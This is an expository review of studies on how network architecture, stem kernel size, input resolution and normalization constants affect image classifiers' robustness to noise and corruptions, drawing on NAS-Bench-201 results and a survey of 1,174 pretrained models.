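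## 6,466 small networks trained the same way and tested on CIFAR-10-C

Researchers in neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, often train thousands of networks with the same recipe and publish the results as a table, so that others can compare search methods without training any networks. Such a table is also useful for studying robustness because it removes the largest confounder, differences in training recipe. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested every network from one of these tables on CIFAR-10-C and under adversarial attacks.

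### One cell, six choices

The table is NAS-Bench-201, which Dong and Yang published in 2020. Each network repeats one cell design 15 times, and only that design varies between networks. Every network starts with a 3×3 convolution with 16 output channels, followed by three groups of five cells with 16, 32 and 64 channels. A fixed residual block between groups halves the height and width. Global average pooling and a linear layer then produce the class scores.

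A cell has four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, and each node is a feature map. Node 0 is the cell's input and node 3 its output. An edge runs from every node to every later one, which makes six edges, and each node adds up whatever arrives on its incoming edges. Every edge carries one of five operations:

| Operation | What it passes on | Kernel weights | Noise gain if the input noise is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
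| Zero | Nothing (the edge disappears) | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | An unchanged copy | 0 | 1 |
| 1×1 convolution | A mixture of the channels at one pixel | 1 | Depends on the weights, but it cannot average neighbours |
| 3×3 convolution | A mixture of the channels over nine pixels | 9 | Depends on the weights, and it can average neighbours |
| 3×3 average pooling | The mean of nine pixels in each channel | 0 | 1/9 |

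Choosing one of five operations for each of six edges gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, but many of them compute the same thing. If the edge from node 0 to node 1 is a skip, for example, node 1 is a copy of the input, and it makes no difference whether a later operation reads from node 0 or node 1. After removing such duplicates, Jung and colleagues had 6,466 designs. With 15 corruptions at five severities, the CIFAR-10-C part of their dataset contains 484,950 accuracy figures.

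A cell has between 0 and 54 of the kernel weights counted in the table, which Jung and colleagues call cell kernel parameters. Because the outer structure is fixed, each one adds about 27,000 weights to the network. The largest design has about 1.5 million weights, compared with about 36 million in the Wide ResNet-28-10 from the earlier comparisons.

### What the shared recipe does and does not control

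Every network was trained for 200 epochs with the same optimizer settings and no extra tuning for any design. The only augmentations were random flips and crops, so no network was trained on added noise. Differences in accuracy on noisy images therefore come from either the cell or chance, which makes this dataset the cleanest test of architecture alone among the CIFAR-10 studies.

Jung and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each design, so small differences may be due to chance. Changing only the random seed can shift mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about a point, so a gap of that size between two particular cells is weak evidence that one is more robust. A pattern across hundreds of cells is much more reliable.

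The search space is also narrow. Every network has the same stem, width, number of cells and downsampling, so the dataset provides no evidence about how these affect robustness. It only compares ways of connecting a few standard operations inside a small residual network.

### A mean that says little about noise

In a scatter plot of all the designs, clean accuracy ranges from about 50% to about 95%, and mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions ranges from about 20% to 58.55%. The best design's mean is about 19 points below that of the clean-trained Wide ResNet of Yin and colleagues, which averaged 77.3% on a slightly different list of corruptions. One likely reason is that the Wide ResNet is far larger.

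Jung and colleagues plot the spread of accuracy under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at each severity, and they released the results for every network. But their table comparing search methods gives only one number for CIFAR-10-C, the mean accuracy over all the corruptions. Designs chosen for clean accuracy alone reached a mean of 55.52% to 56.90%. The best design in the whole space reached 58.55%, only 1.7 to 3.0 points higher.

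This suggests that choosing a network by clean accuracy alone sacrifices little robustness, averaged over corruptions. The gap may be even smaller than it looks, because 58.55% is the highest of 6,466 single results on the same test images, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The network that scored 58.55% would probably score a little lower if retrained.

The table shows almost nothing about noise robustness, because the three noise types make up only one fifth of the mean. If the gap of 1.7 to 3.0 points came entirely from noise, noise accuracy would differ by 8 to 15 points. A design that is 12 points better than another on noise and 3 points worse on the other 12 corruptions would have the same mean.

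By the same arithmetic, the winning design's published mean of 58.55% is compatible with very different noise accuracies. If the design averaged 58.55% on the other 12 corruptions, its noise accuracy would also be 58.55%. If it averaged 65% on them, its noise accuracy would be about 33%, because each additional point on the other corruptions means four points less on noise.

### Does clean accuracy predict the ranking?

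Jung and colleagues also used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' ranking by clean accuracy with their ranking by accuracy on a given corruption. The coefficient is calculated over all pairs of networks, about 20.9 million here, and equals the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Jung and colleagues describe clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images as mostly uncorrelated.

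That seems hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. If the two rankings were unrelated, designs chosen for clean accuracy would do no better than typical ones on corrupted images, but they come within three points of the best. Jung and colleagues also note that clean accuracy has a more linear relation to mean corruption accuracy than to adversarial accuracy.

These measures probably differ because they weigh the networks differently. A scatter plot of accuracies from 50% to 95% is dominated by weak networks, which do badly on clean and corrupted images alike. A rank correlation counts every pair of networks equally, including those whose clean accuracies are within a point of each other, where the order is partly chance. The corruptions also differ greatly in how much they lower accuracy. Changed brightness has little effect on a good network, so the ranking under it should resemble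 the clean one. Noise removes a third or more of a clean-trained network's accuracy, which leaves far more room for the order to change. Clean accuracy is therefore useful for discarding bad designs but a poor guide for choosing among good ones when noise matters.

### The cells that did best

The winner on clean accuracy and the winner on mean corruption accuracy differ in only two of their six operations:

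| Edge | Best clean accuracy (design 13714) | Best mean corruption accuracy (design 3456) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 3×3 convolution | 3×3 convolution |
| 0 → 2 | 3×3 convolution | Zero |
| 1 → 2 | 3×3 convolution | 3×3 convolution |
| 0 → 3 | Skip | Skip |
| 1 → 3 | 1×1 convolution | 3×3 convolution |
| 2 → 3 | 3×3 convolution | 3×3 convolution |

The two cells have 37 and 36 kernel parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. In design 3456, every route from input to output other than the skip passes through two or three 3×3 convolutions in a row, so each output value depends on a 5×5 or 7×7 neighbourhood. Design 13714 also has a route through one 3×3 and one 1×1 convolution, which covers only 3×3 pixels. A wider neighbourhood lets a network average out noise over more pixels, but a single pair of cells, each trained once, can't establish that this is the reason.

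Jung and colleagues then took the network with the highest clean accuracy and changed one operation at a time. It has six edges with four alternatives each, and all 24 resulting networks had lower clean accuracy and lower mean corruption accuracy. A search that changes one operation at a time and accepts only improvements would stop there, although a network with higher corruption accuracy is only two changes away. Some of the 24 changes replaced a convolution with average pooling. One of these, on the edge from node 1 to node 2, improved accuracy under attack but not on corruptions. Average pooling's low noise gain therefore did not raise mean corruption accuracy, though it may have helped on noise alone.

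Networks with more convolution weights generally had higher corruption accuracy, and this trend was clearer than the one for accuracy under attack. To separate layout from size, Jung and colleagues looked at the 408 designs with exactly 18 cell kernel parameters, meaning two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. The best 20 of these had mean corruption accuracies of roughly 54% to 56%, only three or four points below the best design overall, which has twice as many kernel parameters. Almost none of the 20 had a convolution running directly from the input to node 2 or to the output, and all had a convolution or average pooling on the edge from node 0 to node 1. Most had their convolutions stacked one after the other.

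Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions improves robustness, and that a single convolution directly connecting a cell's input to its output makes the network more sensitive. A skip connection in the same place did no apparent harm when stacked convolutions ran in parallel. They present this as a first observation based on mean corruption accuracy and adversarial accuracy, so it does not show whether stacking helps against noise in particular.

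### The range of 20% to 41%

The study's most quoted result is that, among those same 408 designs, networks with the same number of parameters range from 20% to 41% in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy here is each network's mean accuracy over four adversarial attack methods at a range of strengths, so the result does not measure robustness to noise.

Attacks and random noise are very different tests because only an attack chooses its changes to cause an error. Design 0 in the dataset has a clean accuracy of 85.6%. Its accuracy fell to 3.4% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that took 40 small steps toward an error and could change each value by at most 2/255, or 0.008. The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of 0.04, five times that limit.

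The cells most robust to attacks also mostly differed from those most robust to corruptions. In the group of 408, only four designs rank in the top 20 for both. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but a designer who picked a cell for its adversarial ranking would usually miss the best ones for corruptions.

Adversarial training can change this relation. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers the same search space, but with networks trained on adversarial images. The rank correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy under noise was about 0.98 for Gaussian and shot noise and 0.95 for impulse noise. The researchers also found that the clean-trained dataset is an unreliable guide to which designs do well after adversarial training. The robustness ranking of architectures therefore depends partly on the training method, and a ranking measured under clean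 training holds only for clean training.

### The Jacobian norm as a predictor

Testing a network on 75 sets of corrupted images takes 75 times as long as testing it on clean ones, and the network must be trained first. Jung and colleagues used their dataset to check whether a quantity measured without training could replace these tests. One candidate was the size of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input.

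For CIFAR-10 the Jacobian J has ten rows, one per class score, and 3,072 columns, one per input value. The entry J_ij is the change in score i per unit change in input value j. For small noise n, the scores change by approximately Jn:

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + Jn

Under independent noise of variance σ², each row of J acts like a filter, with a noise gain equal to the sum of its squared entries. Adding up the ten rows gives the expected squared length of the total change:

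E‖Jn‖² = σ² · ‖J‖²

Here ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all 30,720 squared entries. Its square is the whole network's noise gain, summed over the ten outputs.

A small norm does not guarantee correct answers, however, because errors also depend on the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, as in the linear account of noise. The gradient of that gap is the difference between the two classes' rows of J, and its length is at most √2·‖J‖. With σ = 0.1 and a norm of 10, the probability that the rival scores higher is at most 0.02% if the gap is 5 and at most 24% if the gap is 1. Doubling all of a network's scores would double its Jacobian norm without changing any prediction, noisy or clean.

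Training-free measurements are also limited because they use random weights. They can detect that a cell averages its input or adds several paths together, but not which features the network will later learn. Yin and colleagues found with their heat maps that clean training tends to make networks highly sensitive to fine detail, and untrained networks lack that sensitivity.

### Fifteen cheap predictors

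Two of the same researchers returned to the question in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023), which used a larger set of 15 predictors on the same 6,466 designs. They are called zero-cost proxies because most need only one forward and one backward pass through an untrained network. They include the Jacobian norm, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (a measure of how sharply the loss curves) and simple counts of weights and operations. Another, jacov, measures whether the network's output reacts in different ways to different images. If a network responds to all images in the same way before training, it should be harder to train it to tell them apart.

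Lukasik and colleagues fed all 15 into a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the designs, tested it on the rest, and scored it by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the forest explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. The attacks could change each input value by at most 1/255.

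| Accuracy to predict (CIFAR-10) | R² with all 15 predictors | R² with only the most important one |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.97 | 0.84 (jacov) |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 0.88 | 0.41 (snip) |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 (jacov) |
| PGD with adaptive steps (APGD) | 0.66 | 0.002 (jacov) |
| Attack without gradients (Square) | 0.75 | 0.16 (snip) |

Snip estimates how much removing individual weights would change the loss. A single predictor does well for clean accuracy, but predicting robustness takes many predictors together. Removing the most important predictor from the full set made little difference, which suggests that the predictors carry overlapping information. The Jacobian norm was never the most important predictor on CIFAR-10 or the two other image sets.

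None of this is evidence about noise, since Lukasik and colleagues predicted only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Predicting accuracy under noise would take little extra compute, because the dataset already contained noise results for every design. The predictors themselves take almost no compute, but the approach as a whole takes more than its name implies, because the forest was fitted to about 5,170 designs that someone had already trained and attacked.

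The predictors may also be specific to this search space. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) compares them on NAS-Bench-201 and on the much larger NAS-Bench-101. All of them correlated much less with clean accuracy on the larger space, and four correlations went from positive to negative. *ZAPS* (2026) combines 13 of the predictors, whose rank correlations with clean CIFAR-10 accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 range from −0.27 to 0.78. Since a predictor's correlation can change sign between search spaces even for clean accuracy, which is easier to predict, it needs to be checked again before it is used to predict noise robustness.

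### A search where clean and corrupted accuracy rose together

An earlier study gives opposing evidence on whether clean accuracy carries over to corrupted images. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2019) describes NSGANetV1, a search that evolves a population of designs toward high accuracy and few arithmetic operations. It chooses from about 10³³ possible cell designs. The search ran on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and used no corrupted images. Five of the resulting designs were retrained on CIFAR-10, and their clean accuracy ranged from 95.3% (0.2 million weights) to 98.0% (4 million weights).

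Lu and colleagues then picked representative networks of similar complexity from several families, some designed by hand and some found by search, and tested them on all 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C (15 main and four extra). Networks with higher clean accuracy also had higher accuracy on corrupted images, and the NSGANetV1 designs were noticeably better than the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that clean and corrupted accuracy appear to be positively correlated. They stressed that none of the networks was robust, least of all to attacks.

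The results from Lu and colleagues are weaker evidence than those from the 6,466 networks, but don't contradict them. Lu and colleagues chose only a handful of networks, so a rising trend could come from which ones they chose. They averaged over 19 corruptions, of which four are noise, so their mean is about as uninformative about noise accuracy as the mean over 15. They trained for 600 epochs with a recipe taken mostly from earlier work on searched cells. It included random dropping of paths inside the cell, an extra classifier partway through the network, and cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image. This recipe may not have given hand-designed networks their best results.

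The outcomes are compatible if average accuracy under corruption follows clean accuracy across a wide range of networks, while accuracy under noise follows it poorly among networks with high clean accuracy. A published result for PC-DARTS, another searched network, supports this. *DARTSRepair* (2022) uses PC-DARTS, which was found by gradient-based search, as its baseline. The network's accuracy was 97.0% on clean images and averaged about 83% over the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions, but it was only 49.4% under shot noise and 58.1% under impulse noise.

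The Wide ResNet of Yin and colleagues had slightly lower clean accuracy than PC-DARTS, 96.3%, but scored 67.7% under shot noise, 18 points more. Under impulse noise it was about four points worse. Differences between laboratories may explain part of the gap under shot noise, but PC-DARTS was also ten points below the Wide ResNet of Ford and colleagues. So among networks above 95% clean accuracy, an extra point on clean images does not guarantee a better result on noisy ones.

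### Searches that use corrupted images

If clean accuracy is a poor guide to noise robustness among good networks, an architecture search could use corrupted images directly, as *DARTSRepair* does. It starts with a network found by an ordinary search, collects a few images that the network misclassifies under a particular corruption, such as Gaussian noise, and uses them to revise the architecture. Guiding the revision with a selected core set of these failures worked much better than basic variants of the repair for all three search methods tested.

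That is evidence that architecture can be adjusted toward a particular corruption, but it falls outside clean training because noise influences the choice of architecture. Part of any gain may come from the noisy examples rather than from general properties of the layers. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) also trains the search on noisy images, but does so to save time, since they are faster to make than adversarial ones. It evaluates the resulting networks by clean accuracy and resistance to attacks, so it does not show whether using noise in the search produces networks that handle noise.

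Much of the other work on searching for robust architectures targets a different kind of robustness. The searches that *HERCULES* (2026) compares include several aimed at adversarial accuracy and others aimed at robustness to "hardware noise". Hardware noise is error inside analog chips, which store a network's weights imprecisely, and the input image stays clean. One hardware-noise search produced a CIFAR-10 network with 80.6% accuracy on ideal hardware and 78.4% with the chip's errors. That small loss does not show how well the network would classify a grainy photograph.

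## First-layer kernel size and input resolution in 1,174 pretrained models

NAS-Bench-201 holds the stem and the input size fixed. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim et al., 2025) studied how both affect noise robustness on larger images. It tested 1,174 pretrained classifiers from timm, a public library of image models, with Gaussian noise added only to the test images, and looked for design features that the more robust models shared.

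They report four such features: larger stem kernels, lower input resolution, average pooling rather than max pooling, and supervised vision transformers rather than CLIP ones. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then combines information across the patches. Its stem is a convolution whose kernel and stride both equal the patch size. Supervised ViTs learn from labelled images, while CLIP models learn to match images with captions.

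The survey covers models that many groups trained in many ways. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained their own ResNets under one recipe and added theorems that might explain the patterns.

### The noise gain of a larger kernel

A k×k averaging filter has k² weights of 1/k² each, so its noise gain, the sum of the squared weights, is

k² · (1/k²)² = 1/k²

The standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of k. The table starts from σ = 0.10, the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

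| Averaging filter | Noise gain | Standard deviation left from 0.10 | Share of a 32×32 image covered | Share of a 224×224 image covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1/9 | 0.033 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 5×5 | 1/25 | 0.020 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 7×7 | 1/49 | 0.014 | 4.8% | 0.10% |
| 15×15 | 1/225 | 0.007 | 22% | 0.45% |

Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues extends this result to a family of low-pass filters. Let K̂(ω) be the factor by which a filter multiplies a wave pattern of frequency ω. The theorem assumes that, for every kernel size k,

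|K̂(ω)| ≤ (1 + βk‖ω‖)^−(1+δ)

with the same positive constants β and δ throughout. The noise gain is then at most C/k², where C does not depend on k. The proof uses the fact that a filter's noise gain equals its squared response averaged over all frequencies. Under the assumption, a filter passes little beyond a distance of about 1/(βk) from frequency zero. The frequencies it does pass fill a disc whose area shrinks as 1/k², and white noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so the share that gets through shrinks at the same rate.

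Theorem 2 extends this reasoning to shrinking an image. Shrinking without a filter, by keeping only every s-th pixel, leaves the noise variance of the remaining pixels unchanged. If a low-pass filter about s pixels wide is applied first, the noise gain is at most C′/s². For example, halving height and width by averaging 2×2 blocks leaves a quarter of the noise variance.

Simulations by Kim and colleagues agree closely with both formulas. An 8×8 averaging filter had a measured noise gain of 0.01558, against a predicted 0.01563. However, the simulations used averaging filters, and a network could learn other filters.

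### What first layers learn

Theorem 1 applies to a trained classifier only if its stem is a low-pass filter. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) measured the frequency content of the filters in VGG11, a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions, before and after training. On CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 shifted toward low frequencies during training, but those in the stem (layer 1) did not. On ImageNet, the filters in every layer except the stem shifted toward low frequencies.

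Smoothing in the second layer is a poor substitute for smoothing in the first, because by then a ReLU has turned part of the noise into an upward shift that averaging can't remove. Tomasini and colleagues say this is why networks become more sensitive to noise as they train. They also found that networks with lower test error tended to be more sensitive to white noise, even when the training images contained a little noise. *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response* (2018) describes a similar earlier proposal, that CNNs are sensitive to weak noise because their filters fail to suppress high frequencies.

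Noise gain is also an incomplete measure, because a filter must preserve the signal as well as reduce the noise. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) uses two 3×3 edge detectors, Sobel and Prewitt, as its introductory example. Their squared weights add up to 12 and 6, so Sobel lets through twice as much noise variance. But Sobel responds more strongly to an edge, with an output of 4 for a clean step from 0 to 1, compared with 3 for Prewitt. Relative to the noise, Sobel's response is about 6% weaker than Prewitt's.

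A large kernel can help without smoothing. For example, a 7×7 filter whose columns alternate between weights of +1/49 and −1/49 responds to one-pixel stripes as strongly as the averaging filter responds to a flat area, and both filters have a noise gain of 1/49. The alternating filter responds most strongly at a high frequency, so it does not satisfy the assumption of Theorem 1. The low-pass condition is therefore sufficient for a low noise gain but not necessary. A larger kernel may help because a pattern that covers more pixels is easier to detect in noise.

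ViT patch sizes also differ in how much of each patch the stem can keep. ViT-B turns each patch into 768 numbers. A 16×16-pixel colour patch contains 768 values, so the stem can pass on everything in it, including noise. A 32×32 patch contains 3,072 values, so the stem has to discard at least three quarters of the directions of variation, and clean training doesn't ensure that it discards the noisiest ones.

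### The gain of 506 places

For the survey, Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44 to ImageNet test images, which runs from slightly above severity 3 of ImageNet-C to beyond severity 5. They ranked all the models by clean accuracy and again by accuracy under noise. Their score is the difference:

rank difference = rank under noise − rank on clean images

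A negative number means a model moved up. The largest gain in the paper's results on stem size, also given in its abstract, is 506 places, for a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches. The table below compares it with the 16-pixel version and adds the other four pairs that have the same training label and take 224×224 images. The accuracy drop here is for this Gaussian noise alone.

| Training | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Drop | Rank, clean → noisy | Rank difference |
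|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 16 | 79.15 | 62.21 | 16.9 | 862 → 487 | −375 |
| ImageNet-1k | 32 | 74.90 | 58.44 | 16.5 | 1075 → 569 | −506 |
| ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 16 | 84.53 | 71.19 | 13.3 | 257 → 192 | −65 |
| ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 32 | 80.71 | 65.31 | 15.4 | 719 → 392 | −327 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then 1k | 16 | 85.29 | 67.06 | 18.2 | 182 → 340 | +158 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then 1k | 32 | 81.93 | 63.94 | 18.0 | 591 → 428 | −163 |
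| CLIP (LAION-2B), then 1k | 16 | 85.47 | 67.88 | 17.6 | 168 → 311 | +143 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B), then 1k | 32 | 82.58 | 63.09 | 19.5 | 504 → 450 | −54 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B), then 12k and 1k | 16 | 86.17 | 71.24 | 14.9 | 114 → 189 | +75 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B), then 12k and 1k | 32 | 83.30 | 65.57 | 17.7 | 419 → 386 | −33 |

The model with 32-pixel patches had the better rank difference in all five pairs, but the model with 16-pixel patches was more accurate under noise in all five, by 3.1 to 5.9 points. The 32-pixel model lost less accuracy to noise in two pairs, by under half a point, and more in the other three, by two to three points. In another four pairs, which take 384×384-pixel images, the 16-pixel model was also always more accurate under noise.

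Kim and colleagues recommend the ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, as an example of their design rules. The version with 16-pixel patches is 3.8 points better on clean images and 5.9 points better on noisy ones.

### How rank difference rewards low clean accuracy

In the ImageNet-1k pair, the 16-pixel model leads by 4.25 points on clean images and by 3.77 points on noisy ones, so noise hardly changes the accuracy gap. Its lead in rank, however, shrinks from 213 places to 82. This is because the models' accuracies are so close together on clean images that a small gap can span hundreds of places, and they spread out under noise.

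A model's starting rank also limits how many places it can gain. The best model on clean images can't gain any, while one ranked 1,075th can gain up to 1,074. If noise had reshuffled the ranking at random, a model starting at 1,075 would have ended up at about 588 on average, a gain of about 488 places. The clean and noisy rankings are not independent, but any imperfect match between them moves weak models up and strong models down on average. For example, a 32-pixel ViT-B trained with an optimizer called SAM lost 22.4 points under noise and still gained 353 places, while the 16-pixel model pretrained on ImageNet-21k lost 13.3 points and gained only 65.

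Kim and colleagues defend the score by assuming that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise increases, A(τ) ≈ p − ρτ, where p is clean accuracy, τ the noise strength and ρ the rate of loss. Model i then overtakes a better model j once the noise exceeds

τ* = (p_j − p_i) / (ρ_j − ρ_i)

and the rank difference counts the net number of such overtakings. That is correct as far as it goes. But the count depends on how many models lie just above and below a given model as well as on its rate of loss. They also caution against reading the absolute value as a measure of robustness, and propose comparing the scores of two architectures instead. The pairs in the table are exactly such comparisons, and they come out the wrong way round.

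The 32-pixel models are not fragile, however. Median accuracy was about 82% on clean images and about 58% under noise, so a typical model lost roughly 24 points. The two ImageNet-1k models each lost about 17, whatever their patch size. Large patches also look better when models are compared at equal clean accuracy. One 16-pixel model with 81.8% clean accuracy scored 60.9% under noise, while the 32-pixel CLIP model in the third pair, with 81.9% clean accuracy, scored 63.9%. The two had different training data, so patch size may not be the reason for the difference.

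Matching models on clean accuracy is nonetheless a better method than subtracting ranks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that models with higher clean accuracy clearly tended to do better on ImageNet-C. It then compared a ViT and a ResNet-50, both with about 81% clean accuracy. On corrupted images, the ViT scored 58.9% and the ResNet-50 scored 52.0%.

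### Larger patches in other studies

Two other studies varied patch size and reached opposite conclusions. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that ViTs pretrained on large datasets improved when their patches got smaller, which also increases computation. This agrees with the pairs above.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, controlled the training more tightly. They trained four variants of ResNet with one recipe, replacing the usual stem (a 7×7 convolution with stride 2, followed by max pooling) with a ViT-style stem that reads separate patches 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. They adjusted the later layers to keep the amount of computation about the same.

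| Stem, compared with the usual ResNet stem | Change in ImageNet-C error score | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4-pixel patches | −0.4 to +1.1 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| 8-pixel patches | −2.8 to −1.6 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| 16-pixel patches | −5.8 to −4.0 | −2.1 to −1.2 |

The 8-pixel stem lowered the ImageNet-C error score by about two points with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and the 16-pixel stem lowered it by about five points with a loss of one to two. This is decent evidence that a coarser stem helps on ImageNet-C, but the score covers all 15 corruptions, so the gain on noise could be larger or smaller. The coarser stems also changed the kernel size, the stride and where the network downsamples, all at once. Wang and colleagues also tested a stem made of four stacked 3×3 convolutions, which had higher clean accuracy than the 16-pixel stem but a worse ImageNet-C score in all four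 variants.

### Input resolution

The survey gives stronger evidence that lower resolution improves noise robustness than that larger patches do. Kim and colleagues tested nine ViT-B models in both 224×224 and 384×384 pixel versions, with the same patch size and training label. The 384-pixel version had higher clean accuracy every time, by 0.9 to 3.9 points. Under noise, the 224-pixel version was more accurate in six of the nine pairs, less accurate by more than a point in two, and tied in one. Its accuracy dropped less in eight pairs. For example, the 16-pixel-patch model trained on ImageNet-1k scored 79.2% clean and 62.2% noisy at the lower resolution, and 81.1% and 60.2% at the higher one.

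Theorem 2 explains this if the noise is added before the picture is shrunk, because shrinking averages some of the noise away. If the noise is added after resizing, every pixel the network reads is equally noisy at any resolution, and the theorem does not apply. A high-resolution picture then contains more usable information, since a network could in principle average neighbouring pixels itself. A network that does worse at high resolution has not learned to do this, and probably relies on fine detail that noise hides.

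The order of the two operations therefore changes the test. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) tested its models on ImageNet-C at 224 pixels to avoid distorting the corruptions by resizing the images. Similarly, enlarging the already corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C to suit an ImageNet network turns independent pixel noise into blotches several pixels wide, which a small averaging filter can no longer remove.

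### ResNets trained under one recipe

The survey models also differ in their training. Four of the ten in the table are labeled "augreg", for augmentation and regularization, a label that goes with strong image augmentation. Such augmentation can affect robustness more than the stem does. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment raised the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' Wide ResNet on noisy images by almost 18 points without any noise in training. The recipe that Wang and colleagues used includes random erasing, which in its original form fills a rectangle of the image with random values. Networks trained that way may have seen patches of pure noise, so their training was arguably not clean.

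The controlled runs avoid these problems. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, changing the stem kernel or the input resolution and keeping the rest of the recipe the same, apart from a smaller batch in the runs that compared resolutions. They used five small datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 7,000 | 37 |
| Caltech-101 | 9,000 | 101, plus background |
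| FGVC-Aircraft | 10,000 | 102 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 12,000 | 200 |
| Stanford Cars | 16,000 | 196 |

The researchers split each dataset into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test images. They augmented the training images with crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, but not noise. They trained every network for 200 epochs, kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and averaged the results over five seeds. At test time they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.22, so their weakest noise matches the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

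Larger stem kernels raised accuracy under noise, and so did lower input resolutions within the tested range of 224 to 896 pixels a side. The measure was accuracy, so the objections to rank difference don't apply. This is the paper's best evidence that stem kernel size matters, and it is direct evidence about architecture under clean training.

This result is a limited guide to other datasets. With 5,000 to 11,000 training images, these networks are much less accurate than typical ImageNet or CIFAR-10 networks. The closely related ResNet-50-D reached only 67% to 85% on the clean test images and lost 21 to 41 points under noise. Four of the five datasets require fine distinctions, such as telling one bird species from another, which probably makes a clean-trained network rely more on fine detail and leaves more room for a large kernel to help. The gain also does not prove that the kernels worked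 by smoothing, because a larger kernel that detects wider patterns would produce the same result.

### Normalization constants and CLIP models

Models use different constants to normalize the colour channels before the stem. Many supervised ViTs use the "Inception" constants, which divide every channel by 0.5. CLIP models divide by 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276. By Theorem 4, if a network's output changes by at most L per unit change in the normalized input, it changes by at most L/a per unit change in the image, where a is the smallest divisor. For the same L, the bound is 0.5/0.261 ≈ 1.91 times as large with the CLIP constants as with the Inception constants.

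Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models with each set of constants. On the pet images, replacing the CLIP constants with the Inception ones raised one model's accuracy under noise from 76.3% to 87.2% and its clean accuracy from 93.8% to 95.2%. Across six CLIP models, the gain under noise ranged from 6.5 to 21.6 points. The largest gain matches the 21.6-point improvement in the paper's abstract, so that improvement seems to come from a change in preprocessing rather than from a stem or a pooling layer.

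The bound is a weak explanation of these gains. Dividing the input by a smaller number enlarges the image and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A network trained from scratch could cancel the change exactly by scaling down its first-layer weights, which would lower L by the same factor. The bound also only limits how far the output can move. It doesn't measure how far the output does move or how far it must move to change the prediction.

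The divisor alone can't explain the paper's results. The factor of 1.91 applies equally to supervised ViTs, but for the two supervised models in the same pet experiment, switching between these constants changed accuracy under noise by at most one point. The effect therefore also depends on the pretrained weights.

One possible reason is that pretrained weights are tuned to inputs of a particular scale. Switching a CLIP model to the Inception constants feeds it images with about half the contrast it saw in pretraining. The output of its convolution scales with the input, but other parts of the model do not. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same lead researcher, points to the positional embedding, a fixed set of numbers that encodes each patch's position in a ViT. Raising an image's contrast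 makes the patch values larger, so the positional embedding counts for less. The ViTs in that paper were much weaker than CNNs on images with enhanced contrast, and normalizing the patches before adding the positional embedding fixed most of this. A similar imbalance might explain the CLIP results, but this would need to be tested under noise. The constants should matter much less for a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch.

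### Stem kernels on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 networks usually have a 3×3 stem, and it is not obvious that a larger one would help much. A 3×3 averaging filter would already cut the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C from 0.10 to 0.033, which is below the mildest setting. A 3×3 kernel also covers the same fraction of a CIFAR-10 image as a 21×21 kernel does of a 224×224 image, so averaging over it destroys more detail than it would on ImageNet. The tradeoff would probably resemble the one Yin and colleagues found when they put a fixed low-pass filter in front of a Wide ResNet, which gained under six points in accuracy on noisy images and lost almost four on clean ones.

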